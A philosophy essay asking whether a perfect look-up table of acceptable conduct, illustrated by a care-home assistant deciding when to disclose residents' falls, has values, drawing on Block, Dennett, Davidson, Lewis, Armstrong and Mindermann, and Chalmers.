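In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but he attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its processing. If he is right, premise 2 is doubtful and the example supports a form of behaviourism. He cites Wittgenstein for the view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

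The obvious faults in how a machine like this talks all come from giving it too few inputs and outputs. It cannot discuss this morning's news, but Block points out that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe could not either, and that the programmers could update the strings from time to time. It can promise to water the garden but has no hands to do it. A care-home assistant that answered "tell" when a resident fell, and then took no further interest, would seem not to care much about her, since somebody who cared would look in the next morning. Block's robot could water the garden and look in on the resident. If a robot does whatever an intelligent person would do in every situation, a behaviourist can find no fault with it, and must either call it intelligent or look inside.

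McDermott attacks premise 3. He asks us to allow that some computer program could be an accurate model of Aunt Bertha's mind, with her beliefs and intentions, though perhaps without conscious experience. The program runs in a loop. It reads the judge's remark, reacts to it using a store of knowledge, updates the store and begins again. McDermott shows that one can turn this program into a table by steps of the kind that compilers use to make software run faster:

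1. Replace the instruction to react to the judge's remark with a separate branch for each remark the judge could make.
2. Within each branch the remark is now fixed, so work out the reply and the updated knowledge in advance and write them in.
3. Do the same for the judge's next remark in every branch, and continue until no branch has any time left.

The result is a gigantic list of instructions, each giving the reply to one possible series of remarks. This is Block's table in another form. The original program may have had a record that Bertha's husband is Herb. The final list has no such record, but "Herb" appears as the reply in every branch where the judge asks for her husband's name.

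None of these steps changes how the program would respond to anyone, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which it stops being intelligent. He concludes that if the original program had mental states, the table does too. We therefore cannot dismiss the table's intelligence without argument.

This is the best case for the table, but the lack of a clear stopping point does not settle the matter. A man can go bald one hair at a time, and there is still a difference between being bald and having a full head of hair. The second step also does more than reword the program, because it moves all the program's processing to before the judge arrives. The care-home engineers compare safety with privacy in all 10,000 cases when they run the rule to complete their table, so when a resident speaks, the finished table only looks up an entry, without comparing the two.

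McDermott himself makes a similar point about tables that people write. He imagines actors who record replies for Aunt Bertha one remark ahead of the judge, then two, then three, until they have recorded the entire tree before the test begins. He says the judge is still talking to the actors at every stage, so their table is only a transmission line with a delay. The same reasoning seems to apply to a table that records a program's reactions. He could reply that this table is a later form of the program rather than a recording of somebody else, but the thinking behind each answer still happened before the conversation began.

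### From intelligence to values

To turn Block's argument into one about values, we can replace "is intelligent" with "has good values", and sensible replies with acceptable conduct.

1. A machine that looks up its conduct in a complete list of acceptable responses is logically possible.
2. This machine would act acceptably in every possible situation.
3. This machine does not have good values.
4. So acting acceptably in every possible situation is not sufficient for having good values.
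5. Someone with good values could act in exactly the same way in every possible situation.
6. So whether conduct comes from good values depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Premise 5 now requires more of the programmers. McDermott notes that different branches of the tree could have different personalities. This would not matter to a judge, who sees only one branch, but values have to be consistent across branches. Suppose the table alerts the family when a resident has fallen twice, but would not have alerted them if she had fallen three times, because a different programmer wrote that entry. A sensible person might defend either response, but nobody who gave safety a consistent weight would choose both. The programmers therefore have to write every entry for a single character with consistent values.

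Premise 3 seems easier to accept for values than for intelligence. In Block's view the machine has no mental states, and something without mental states has no values. Even a reader who grants the machine some intelligence, because it processes information, may doubt that it cares about anything. Suppose a resident mentions her falls, the machine decides to tell her daughter, and the resident asks why. "Because next time you might break your hip," it replies. The programmers may have had this excellent reason in mind, but the danger to her hip played no part in how the machine reached its decision. It found one entry when she mentioned the falls and another when she asked why.

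We may not need the table to refute behaviourism about values, however. Values are more like desires than like intelligence, and Block thinks that older arguments had already refuted behaviourist accounts of desire. Chisholm and Geach argued that what a desire leads someone to do depends on what she believes, and the same is true of values. A carer who values a resident's safety will ring the resident's daughter only if she believes that the daughter will help, and not if she believes that the daughter is stealing from her mother.

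The example of the perfect actor also applies to values. It seems possible to pretend perfectly to have good values, even though it seems impossible to pretend perfectly to be intelligent. The actor needs to know what a good person would do, but she need not care about it for its own sake. Her motive has to be unusual, though. If she only wants a good reputation, she will behave worse when she is certain that nobody can find out, so her policy differs from a good person's. Suppose instead that she believes her dead mother sees everything and will punish her for any lapse, and that no evidence could change her mind. Fear would then make her act well in every possible situation.

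McDermott argues that Chisholm and Geach's objection loses its force if the conversation has a fixed length. Only a finite number of things can then happen, so in principle one could define each of Aunt Bertha's beliefs and desires by a huge list of the ways she would behave if she had it, without mentioning any other mental state. This may answer Chisholm and Geach, but it does not help with the frightened carer, because her behaviour would match the list for "values the residents' safety" in every detail.

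The frightened carer cares very much about what happens to her, so she does have values, though not the ones her conduct suggests. Her case shows that someone can act well in every situation without having *good* values. Block says in a footnote that his machine is not an actor of this kind, since it has no mental states to hide. If he is right, the table also shows that a thing could act well in every situation without having any values at all.

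### Whose values are in the table?

Even if the table has no values of its own, its answers seem to express somebody's. Block says that all the intelligence his machine exhibits is that of its programmers, but he doesn't think this is true of every programmed machine. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents did a lot to produce it. In Block's machine, somebody thought of every reply. If it makes a clever pun, the cleverness belongs to the programmer who thought of it. The two care-home assistants differ in a similar way. When the rule leads one assistant to tell a family about an itchy rash, that may be a case none of the engineers ever considered, whereas an engineer who filled in the table by hand would have considered it and chosen the answer.

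But values do not pass from author to table as easily as cleverness does. Jones has to be clever, at least for a moment, to think of a clever pun, but he can write a kind remark without being kind. Suppose Jones does not mind if swindlers rob the residents. His job is to write what Aunt Bertha would say, and she would warn the residents, so he writes a warning. Writing it takes skill on Jones's part, but the concern it expresses is Bertha's. If Jones made Bertha up, perhaps nobody has the values that the table expresses, just as nobody has the courage that a timid novelist gives an invented hero.

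Block compares his machine with a two-way radio. If you talk to an intelligent person over a radio, sensible replies come out of it, but nobody thinks the radio is intelligent. Both devices only relay someone else's intelligence. However, the person at the other end of the radio has to hear your question, while the programmers never see what the judge types. This difference matters a good deal for values. A carer who hears a frightened resident over the radio and decides to ring her son is responding to that resident. The programmers made their decision about an imaginary resident, perhaps before the real one was born, so although they may have cared about people in her position, they never cared about her in particular.

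In his blog post *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how such a "giant lookup table", or GLUT, could come to exist. His topic is consciousness, and whether a table that behaved just like a person would be a *zombie*, which acts as if it were conscious but is not. He complains that philosophers just suppose that the table exists. A table that writes philosophy papers is extremely improbable, so something must explain how anyone came to have that particular table. The obvious explanation is that somebody took a complete description of a human brain and computed its response to every possible input. The table is then no more a zombie than a mobile phone, which can also talk about consciousness because there is a conscious person on the other end of the line.

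A philosopher might say instead that the table came from a random process. Yudkowsky then asks how anyone picked it out from all the others. If someone searched a vast bin of tables for one that sounded human, he argues, the consciousness was in whatever did the choosing. If the philosopher insists that the draw was pure luck, the improbability comes from the philosopher, who specified that outcome. If someone really did draw such a table by chance, Yudkowsky thinks it would not be conscious.

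We can ask the same question about a table of good conduct. The miniature care home has 10,000 cases with two possible answers each, so there are 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible tables, a number with 3,011 digits. Exactly one table agrees with the engineers' rule in every case. An inspector who found that table could be confident that its makers had used the rule or something equivalent to it. In a related point, Yudkowsky argues that people who expect an arbitrarily designed AI to turn out to be moral need to explain how anyone picked such a design out of a huge space of possibilities.

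The table's source explains why its answers are good, but does not give it values. Two tables could match entry for entry even if conscientious nurses wrote one and the other was a cosmic accident. They would always work in the same way. Anyone who says that only the nurses' table has good values must hold that a thing's values depend on its history as well as on what now goes on inside it. Neither Block nor Yudkowsky needs this claim. Block thinks that the accidental machine and the programmers' machine are equally mindless, and Yudkowsky places the consciousness in whatever produced the table.

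The inspector has a more practical reason to care about the table's history. Any real table will have gaps, and if nurses wrote it, she can ask them what they would have put in the gaps.

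## Accounts on which behaviour is enough: revealed preference and interpretation

Many economists and some philosophers would reject the premise that a complete table has no values. According to revealed preference theory, to prefer one thing to another is just to choose it, or be disposed to choose it, when both are available. According to interpretationism, a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of what it does. Neither definition refers to how the system arrives at its choices. If either is right, the care-home engineers' finished table may value privacy and safety as much as their rule does.

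### From choices to a utility function

Suppose a resident has fallen twice and the assistant has three options: tell her daughter, tell only the nurse, or keep quiet. Sometimes only two of these are available, and the table has an entry for each pair. When telling the daughter is available, the entry is to tell her. When the choice is between telling only the nurse and keeping quiet, the entry is to tell the nurse. These entries rank the options, so we can number them 3, 2 and 1 and say that the table always picks the option with the higher number.

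The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, for any finite set of options, a utility function that assigns higher numbers to preferred options exists exactly when the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. An agent *weakly prefers* B to A if it ranks B at least as high as A. Its preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, it weakly prefers one to the other. They are *transitive* if, whenever it weakly prefers B to A and C to B, it also weakly prefers C to A.

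This is a real restriction on tables. With three options and no ties, there are eight ways to fill in the three entries, and two of them are circular, so no numbers fit them. With ten options there are 45 pairs. If the engineers filled in those entries by tossing a coin, the chance of a transitive result would be about one in ten million. Researchers now check language models for transitivity. Circular preferences also look irrational, because someone with them might pay to swap one option for another until she was back where she started, with less money.

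The numbers 3, 2 and 1 give only the order of the options, so 100, 7 and 0 would work equally well. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to measure the distances between options. Suppose the assistant can leave a message that may or may not reach the daughter. If the table prefers leaving the message to telling the nurse whenever the chance of success is above three-quarters, and prefers telling the nurse whenever it is below, then telling the nurse is three-quarters of the way up a scale from silence to telling the daughter. If its choices among lotteries also meet some further conditions, the table maximises expected utility. The zero and the unit of the scale are still arbitrary, as with temperature, so the numbers do not measure how strongly the assistant cares about the options.

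A table easily meets the first condition. If preferring is just choosing, and the system must always do something, its preferences are automatically complete. The partial table would then prefer not to tell the son about his mother's chest pains, although silence is only its default. Someone who thinks of preferences as judgements can say instead that the table has no view about chest pains.

### A summary of choices or a cause of them

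The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend what they call "mindless economics". They hold that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent. On this view a utility function only summarises choices, so the rule and the finished table have the same preferences, and it makes no sense to ask which one really has them.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists have only pots and other remains as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, economists could restrict their evidence to choices and still have theories about the mental states that cause those choices. Dietrich and List argue that economists should take these states to be real, because the best theories of decision-making all contain something that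 plays the role of preferences or beliefs. Scientists provisionally accept whatever their best theories commit them to, as they do with electrons, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories. The philosopher Daniel Hausman also thinks that preferences are real, but he finds the comparison with electrons unnecessary, since beliefs and desires are part of common-sense reality, like tables and chairs.

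The argument supports attributing values to the look-up table less than one might expect. The engineers know that the table never adds anything up, so they have an independent reason to doubt that their rule describes what goes on inside it, even though the rule predicts every entry and so may seem to be the best theory of the table. Dietrich and List borrow a distinction from the decision theorist Peter Wakker. A *paramorphic* model gets the observed choices right, while a *homeomorphic* model also matches the process behind them. The rule is a homeomorphic model of the assistant that runs it but only a paramorphic model of the table.

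The better reading may depend on what we use decision theory for. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers the mentalist reading for describing agents and the behaviourist one for telling them how to choose. A manager who wants to know why the assistant rang the daughter needs to know what produced the call, but she can check whether its choices are consistent by looking only at the choices. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even people who want to explain choices by ordinary beliefs and desires should give "preference" a behavioural meaning. If she is right, the table could have preferences in the economist's sense, but that would not show that it has desires or values.

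Dietrich and List's own position faces a further objection because it relies on the functionalist idea that a state which plays the role of a preference is probably a real preference. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that functionalist hypotheses of this kind reduce to hypotheses about inputs and outputs. If so, mentalists who rely on this idea cannot distinguish the rule from the table either, unless they define the role partly by its inner workings.

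Even if a mentalist grants that the table has a preference ordering, this does not yet show that it has a value system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes total preferences, which take everything into account, from partial preferences, which concern one aspect, such as a building's cost or beauty. Privacy and safety are also such aspects. An assistant that ranks the daughter above the nurse and the nurse above silence might be weighing safety against privacy, or it might give privacy no weight at all. Its choices in other cases would help an observer tell which, but only if the observer already had some idea which aspects to look for.

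### Every table maximises something

Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who likes large apples. Offered a large, a medium and a small one, she politely takes the medium. If the large apple is gone, she takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, since she takes the medium over the small in one case and the small over the medium in the other. But she wants to avoid taking the largest apple on offer, and her choices are consistent once the description of each option includes whether it is the largest. John Broome defends transitivity in general with a similar move. He argues that if the context changes how an agent sees an option, the description of the option should include the context.

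Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, shows that any system can be redescribed as maximising a utility function, whatever its policy. The function is defined over entire histories, each containing everything the system observes and does. It assigns 1 to every history in which the system always acts as its policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. By this construction, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser, and so is a complete look-up table filled in by tossing a coin.

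Shah concludes that consistency theorems alone give us no reason to expect an AI system to pursue goals. We need some further reason to think that it has preferences about how the world turns out. There may well be one, since people train machines to get results, and a machine that went round in circles would do badly. That is a good argument about which systems we are likely to meet, but it does not explain what it is to have a preference.

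Revealed preference theorists must therefore decide which descriptions of the options to allow. If they allow any description, every table has a utility function, so having one does not distinguish one table from another. They can avoid this by allowing only sensible descriptions, counting "the largest apple on offer" as a feature that matters but not "the action my entry lists". But then the choices are no longer enough to determine the preferences, because the theorists also rely on knowledge of what sensible people care about. Even if everyone has this knowledge, it does not come from the choices.

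### One policy, opposite values

Even with the options fixed, we cannot tell what someone values from what she does unless we know how well she pursues it. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good one who is letting her child win. AI researchers who try to infer people's goals from their behaviour often split the problem in two. A *reward function* gives a number to each action in each situation. Shah explains on the podcast AXRP (2020) that a *planner* takes a reward function and a model of the environment and produces a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases.

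In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) suppose that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy. They call a planner and a reward function a *compatible* pair if the planner produces that policy when it receives that reward function. They prove that, for any policy, every reward function belongs to a compatible pair, because some planner produces that policy whatever reward function it receives.

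We can apply this to the finished care-home table. In the case of the two falls, the safety score was 16, the privacy score was 11, and the answer was "tell". Here are four ways to interpret that entry.

| Interpretation | Reward for telling | Reward for silence | How the planner chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It values safety and privacy | 16 | 11 | takes the higher reward |
| It values danger and exposure | −16 | −11 | takes the lower reward |
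| It values nothing | 0 | 0 | ignores rewards and follows the list |
| It values doing what is on the list | 1 | 0 | takes the higher reward |

All four give "tell" here, and they also agree in the other 9,999 cases, provided the first two planners keep quiet when the rewards are equal. The second describes an assistant that wants the residents hurt and humiliated but always does the worst thing by its own standards. The fourth uses the same trick as Shah's utility function.

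Armstrong and Mindermann show that the second interpretation cannot be ruled out as needlessly complicated, though most people would reject it on that ground. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Turning the first interpretation into the second takes two minus signs, so their lengths are nearly the same. The third and fourth are about as short as any interpretation could be. Running the planner on the reward function in any compatible pair gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The third and fourth need only the policy and a few extra lines.

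These results assume a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one a single symbol could stand for the interpretation we like. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not help.

In the care home, the sensible interpretation is short, but simplicity doesn't single it out. With people, simplicity may favour the wrong interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they do not prove, that any account of a person that we would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify all her biases. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

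The inspector can't decide between the interpretations by asking the assistant what it wants, because its answer is one more output, and a complete table already contains it. If it says it was worried about the resident's hip, on the second interpretation this is another failed attempt to upset her.

The four interpretations predict the same conduct but differ on what would help the assistant get what it wants. An engineer trying to help should fit grab rails in the bathroom on the first interpretation and loosen them on the second. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how badly a helper could do without assumptions about the planner. A helper's *regret* is the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function consistent with the evidence on which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

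There may still be a fact about what the assistant values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his manner that he will. If we found that Alice was running a program that works out her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above a half, we would conclude that she wants the money. If the program worked out her chances from Bob's behaviour and called when they were below a half, we would conclude that she wants Bob to win. This inference works only if the parts of the program mean what their labels suggest.

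If the inspector opens the assistant that runs the rule, she will find it comparing two sums, which gives her something to interpret, but in the finished table she will find a device that follows a list. The third interpretation, on which the table values nothing, best matches how it works. So a complete record of behaviour leaves open whether the system has any values, and even whether they are the reverse of what they seem, and looking inside the table does not support the claim that it has values.

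### Charity and real patterns

People often agree about what others want, although the same theorem applies to their judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that we did not get these from observation alone. Interpretationists had already built such assumptions into their theory. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. He argued that the interpreter has to follow a *principle of charity*, which means finding the speaker mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. In his view, a creature that we could not interpret in this way would have no beliefs at all, so charity is not an assumption that might turn out false.

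The principle of charity rules out interpreting the assistant as wanting to injure people and always failing. It is less clear that charity rules out interpreting the table as valuing nothing, because someone who interprets it that way doesn't attribute any mistake to it, but only declines to treat it as an agent. Daniel Dennett gives a reason to treat it as one.

To take Dennett's *intentional stance* towards a system, you work out what a rational agent in its position ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. A good chess player can often predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that the computer wants to win, though nobody can predict it from the voltages in the computer's circuits. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires.

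In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett answers the worry that this view makes beliefs and desires useful fictions. He argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing the data item by item. The finished care-home table passes this test easily. Listing its answers in a fixed order takes 10,000 binary digits, while the rule, with a note on the order of the cases, takes a few lines. A table filled in by coin-tossing would almost certainly have no such description. Dennett can therefore avoid Shah's problem, because a utility function that rewards whatever is on the list is as long as the list and reveals no pattern.

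The partial table does worse, because if the inspector assumes it weighs safety against privacy, she will often mispredict its behaviour outside its stored cases. She would predict it better by treating it as a list with a default.

Simplicity still cannot separate the first interpretation in the table above from its negative, because both compress the answers equally well. Dennett's method separates them by assuming that the agent is rational. Where two rational interpretations work equally well, he accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which is correct.

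Taken literally, then, Dennett's test implies that the complete table has values. How much this means depends on how much behaviour there is to interpret. Dennett was willing to attribute a few simple beliefs even to a thermostat, but he noted that little connects them to temperature in particular, because the same device could control something else. The miniature table has the same weakness. It receives four digits and returns one of two answers, and a factory could use it to sort fruit. A table that talked, fetched nurses and checked on residents the next morning would allow far fewer interpretations.

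Dennett also expected any real system that passed the test to have a rich inner organisation, since a list of responses soon becomes too large to store. But he did not make any particular mechanism a condition of having beliefs. Block could accept Dennett's prediction, because his own machine only had to be logically possible.

### Libraries and librarians

Philosophers have applied these ideas to language models. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider *bibliotechnism*, the view that these models, like photocopiers or printing presses, pass on information but create nothing new. Language models do produce new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that a new sentence can still inherit its meaning from the human writing that the model learned from. They see a harder problem for bibliotechnism in cases where a model seems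 to introduce a new name for a new thing. We could explain these cases by supposing that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, which an interpretationist can do without claiming that it is conscious or even very clever.

Block's machine is about as close to a library as a talking machine could be, because a programmer would have thought of any new name before the machine used it. But an interpretationist who looks only at conduct must call it a librarian, because it answers every question as a good librarian would. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to add a condition to interpretationism that goes beyond conduct.

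Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have used interpretationism to ask what ChatGPT wants. An interpreter might say that it wants to be helpful, or that it wants to produce the words most likely to come next. Where both desires would lead to the same output, the interpreter has to ask which one makes better sense of ChatGPT's conduct as a whole, and the answer will depend partly on her own standards of good sense. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, set a stricter test that requires internal representations as well as dispositions to act. A complete look-up table has all the required dispositions. Its record of inputs also carries information about the resident, so on an undemanding theory of representation it may represent her falls. But nothing in the table represents her safety as something to weigh against her privacy.

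### Davidson and Lewis on what else is needed

Davidson's own theory adds two conditions to charity. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), he imagines that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact copy of him. The Swampman goes home and seems to greet Davidson's friends, but Davidson denies that it recognises them, because it has never met them. He also denies that its words mean anything or that it has any thoughts. On this view, a complete table would lack values on its first day in the care home, however well it behaved, and so would a perfect physical copy of the best nurse in the country. A year's work might not give the table values either, because its record of inputs would grow but every entry would stay exactly as it was before the table met anyone.

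The other condition concerns causes. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Davidson argues that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without performing it *for* that reason. A carer may know that ringing a resident's daughter will keep the resident safe and will also get the carer out of washing up. On his view, the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to ring. So even for Davidson, making sense of an agent's behaviour is not quite enough, although he does not say what the causes must look like inside the agent.

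David Lewis goes further in his own *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens inside him, and asks how these facts settle what Karl believes and desires. Karl's beliefs and desires must make sense of his behaviour, and they must also be roughly the ones he ought to have, given his life so far. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis stressed that the second requirement is essential because behaviour alone always fits perverse interpretations as well as sensible ones.

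But Lewis also thought that a belief or a desire is an inner state with typical causes and effects. So an interpretation could fit everything the table does, attribute only reasonable desires to it, and still be false because no state inside the table has the typical causes and effects of a desire.

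## Functionalism: values as causal roles

Lewis's claim that a desire is an inner state with typical causes and effects is a form of functionalism, which defines a mental state by the job it does, whatever it is made of. Block's *What Is Functionalism?* gives the example of a carburettor, which is anything that mixes fuel and air in an engine, so it can be made of brass or steel. On this view, to value privacy is to have an inner state that does a certain job. The complete table behaves like something that values privacy, but its behaviour doesn't settle whether anything inside it does that job.

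### Putnam's version and Lewis's

Putnam's version comes from the theory of computing. A *machine table* specifies the output and next state for each combination of a machine's possible states and inputs. The table describes how the machine works, and the machine need not look anything up. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block gives the example of a machine that sells Coke for ten cents.

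| Coin | In state S1 | In state S2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nickel | no output; go to S2 | a Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime | a Coke; stay in S1 | a Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

In Block's Coke machine, S2 is the state of having received a nickel towards the next Coke. The machine table specifies nothing else about S2, so it could be a raised lever or a charge in a circuit. On the simplest version of functionalism, each of our mental states is a state like S2 in a vastly larger machine table. Block offers "nickel-desire" as a label for S2, though he adds that no functionalist thinks a Coke machine desires anything.

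Lewis starts from a theory of how mental states interact and turns it into definitions by a method he adapted from Frank Ramsey. Block illustrates this with a toy theory, on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and makes people say "ouch", and worry makes them wrinkle their brows. Replacing the words "pain" and "worry" gives a definition:

Someone is in pain if she is in a state that skin damage causes, that makes her say "ouch", and that causes a second state, which makes her wrinkle her brow.

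The definition mentions skin, noises and brows but contains no mental words, so it is not circular. But it is far too easy to satisfy. Block points out that someone could build a simple machine that satisfies it, with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two suitable states, and the machine would not be in pain. Functionalists therefore need a much richer theory. Lewis takes his from common knowledge about the mind, while Putnam and Jerry Fodor look to scientific psychology.

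### Leaving out the inner states

Both versions mention inner states, but a functionalist could leave them out. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007) call the result "input-output functionalism" in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a chapter of their textbook *Philosophy of Mind and Cognition*. They compare it with the concept of an amplifier, which is anything that turns inputs into correspondingly bigger outputs, however it does so. Unlike behaviourism, the view requires whatever connects the inputs to the outputs to be mostly inside the system. On this view, a person whose normal-looking behaviour was all caused by distant puppeteers would not have a mind. The complete table is inside the assistant, so it meets the requirement.

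Most functionalists also require the inner states to cause one another in the right ways. On their view, a system could have all the input-output relations of someone who wants something without wanting it. Philosophers disagree about Lewis's position. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, counts him as an input-output functionalist. David Chalmers reads him as defining mental states by how they interact with one another. The definition of pain above fits Chalmers's reading better, since it requires one inner state to cause another.

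### What a state must do to be a concern for privacy

We can apply Lewis's method to a value. On a common-sense theory, a carer values privacy if she has a state that does roughly the following.

- **Noticing.** Things that bear on privacy activate it, such as an open bathroom door or a letter left on a table. It draws her attention to them even when nobody has mentioned privacy.
- **Choosing means.** Together with her beliefs, it leads her to do what she thinks will protect privacy. If she believes that the daughter is in the corridor, she lowers her voice.
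- **Competing.** It works against her concern for safety, her wish to be helpful and her love of gossip. When it loses, it still affects how she acts. She tells the daughter about the falls but leaves out what the resident was wearing.
- **Reacting to lapses.** If she believes that she has given something away, it causes regret, and perhaps an apology and more care the next day.
- **Lasting and changing.** It survives from one shift to the next without reminders, and it changes when she finds a reason. If residents tell her that they hate finding out about a friend's death from an empty chair, she may stop treating such news as private.

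The entries on means and competition incorporate Chisholm and Geach's point about desire. The definition also requires *one* state to do all five things. The same concern draws her attention to the letter and later makes her regret having read it aloud.

Suppose a complete table controls a robot that works in the home. It closes doors, lowers its voice and apologises, exactly as the carer would. When it passes the letter, it finds the entry for a history that ends with a letter on a table. A history that ends at the bathroom has a different entry, and if the daughter is in the corridor, the entry is to speak quietly. No belief about the daughter combines with any other state to produce this behaviour. Nothing in the robot weighs privacy against safety either, although the engineers may have done so when they wrote the entries. The robot apologises after a slip because the entry for a history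 with that slip is an apology. If it later seems to change its mind about empty chairs, the engineers wrote that change into the table before the robot met any residents.

Damage would affect a human carer and the table differently. If a stroke weakened a carer's concern for privacy, she would probably become careless about doors, letters and gossip all at once. Damage to the table would remove only the entries stored in the damaged part, so the robot might still keep letters private on Tuesdays but not on Wednesdays. To stop the robot protecting privacy altogether, an engineer would have to find and rewrite every relevant entry, because no single state is active whenever privacy matters.

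The engineers' rule fits the functionalist account only a little better than the table does. It does weigh privacy against safety, but it relies on the nurse to notice everything relevant, its only outputs are to disclose or withhold information, and it doesn't react to its mistakes. A functionalist who denies that the table values privacy should probably deny that the rule does too.

### The table's current position

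The table's defenders can reply that it does have an inner state, which is its current position in the list. In Pelczar's version, a computer replaces someone's brain and runs a huge set of linked spreadsheets. The first column of each sheet lists possible states of the body's sense organs, the second gives a response to each, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. Which sheet is open depends on what has happened so far and helps cause what the body does. The defenders can then group all the sheets on which privacy matters and say that having one of them open *is* the state of being concerned about privacy.

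Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson anticipate this reply. In their example, a man called Jones has a twin with a chip in his head that lists what Jones would do after every possible sequence of inputs for 150 years. They agree that the twin's position in the list depends on his past, but argue that his past doesn't affect what the list contains at any position, because every entry was there from the start. They compare this to a roast duck recipe that ends by referring the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe determines which sauce the cook makes, but it doesn't affect what the sauce recipe contains.

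They think that real thought requires more. If a brain scientist's probe put into your head the key idea for proving Goldbach's conjecture, a famous claim about prime numbers, announcing the proof would not show your intelligence, because the idea did not grow out of your earlier thoughts. In the care home, a carer learns on Monday that a resident's nephew has been stealing. When the nephew asks on Tuesday where the chequebook is, she says she has no idea, because what she came to believe on Monday makes her suspicious. The robot gives the same answer by looking up an entry that somebody wrote before Monday.

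Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's objection to Block's machine concerns what causes what, not simply the fact that everything was settled in advance. If determinism is true, everything is settled in advance for everyone, and they reject the idea that adding some randomness would make anyone more rational. They think ordinary people already know that later beliefs come from earlier ones, so a common-sense functionalist can include this in the definition of belief. They conclude that Block's machine refutes input-output functionalism but not common-sense functionalism. They also think our intuition about the machine is not limited to fantastic cases, since we already say that someone who can find square roots only in a printed table does not fully understand what a square root is.

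This reply needs revising, because an ordinary program's instructions don't change while it runs either. Monday's news changes only the program's stored data, and a defender of the table could say that the record of inputs is the table's stored data. The difference seems to be in what the new data can do. If a program stores "the nephew steals", that will affect what it says about chequebooks, keys and visiting hours, and it can combine with whatever the program learns on Wednesday. In the table, Monday's news moves the machine to another part of the list, where somebody has already written each of those answers separately. No change inside the machine corresponds specifically to the belief about the nephew.

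### Chalmers on what it takes to run a program

To state this difference exactly, a functionalist needs an account of when a physical thing *implements* a computation. Putnam argued that this notion is almost empty, because any ordinary open system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton without inputs. A rock's exact physical condition is different at each moment, so we can label its condition A during the first minute, B during the second, A during the third, and so on. By Putnam's argument, the rock then implements a machine that alternates between A and B.

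Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that going through the right sequence once is not enough. The system must be such that it *would* go from A to B however it came to be in A, and likewise for every other transition in the machine table, including those that never occur. If the automaton takes inputs, the rock cannot implement it, because the rock would have to respond correctly to inputs it never received.

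A look-up table passes this stricter test. A Coke machine could keep a record of every coin it has received and look up the whole record to decide what to do. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten coins, and after 341 of them the machine has received a nickel towards the next Coke. Those 341 records, and the similar ones of other lengths, can count as state S2, and the remaining records as S1. If the machine has any S2 record and receives a nickel, it delivers a Coke and its new record belongs to S1. The other transitions also hold, so the machine fits Block's machine table even though nothing inside it keeps track of what the customer still owes.

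Chalmers proves a general result of this kind. Take any system with the right outputs that also keeps a record of its inputs. Give it a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, to stand for any states the record never reaches. The system then implements *every* finite automaton with those inputs and outputs. One automaton prints 0 whatever number it receives. Another laboriously works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. With a record and a dial, a device that only prints 0 implements both. Chalmers calls this counterintuitive and sees that it threatens functionalism. If mental states were states of this simple kind, functionalism would nearly collapse into behaviourism. (A finite list eventually runs out, and its transitions then fail, but he asks whether a person with a finite life is any better off.)

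Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states, which we would need in order to object that a group of 341 unrelated records is not a real state. He instead describes *combinatorial-state automata*, whose states are lists of components. Each component has several possible values, and rules determine how its next value depends on the others and on the input. To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a separate physical part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the rules require in every combination of values.

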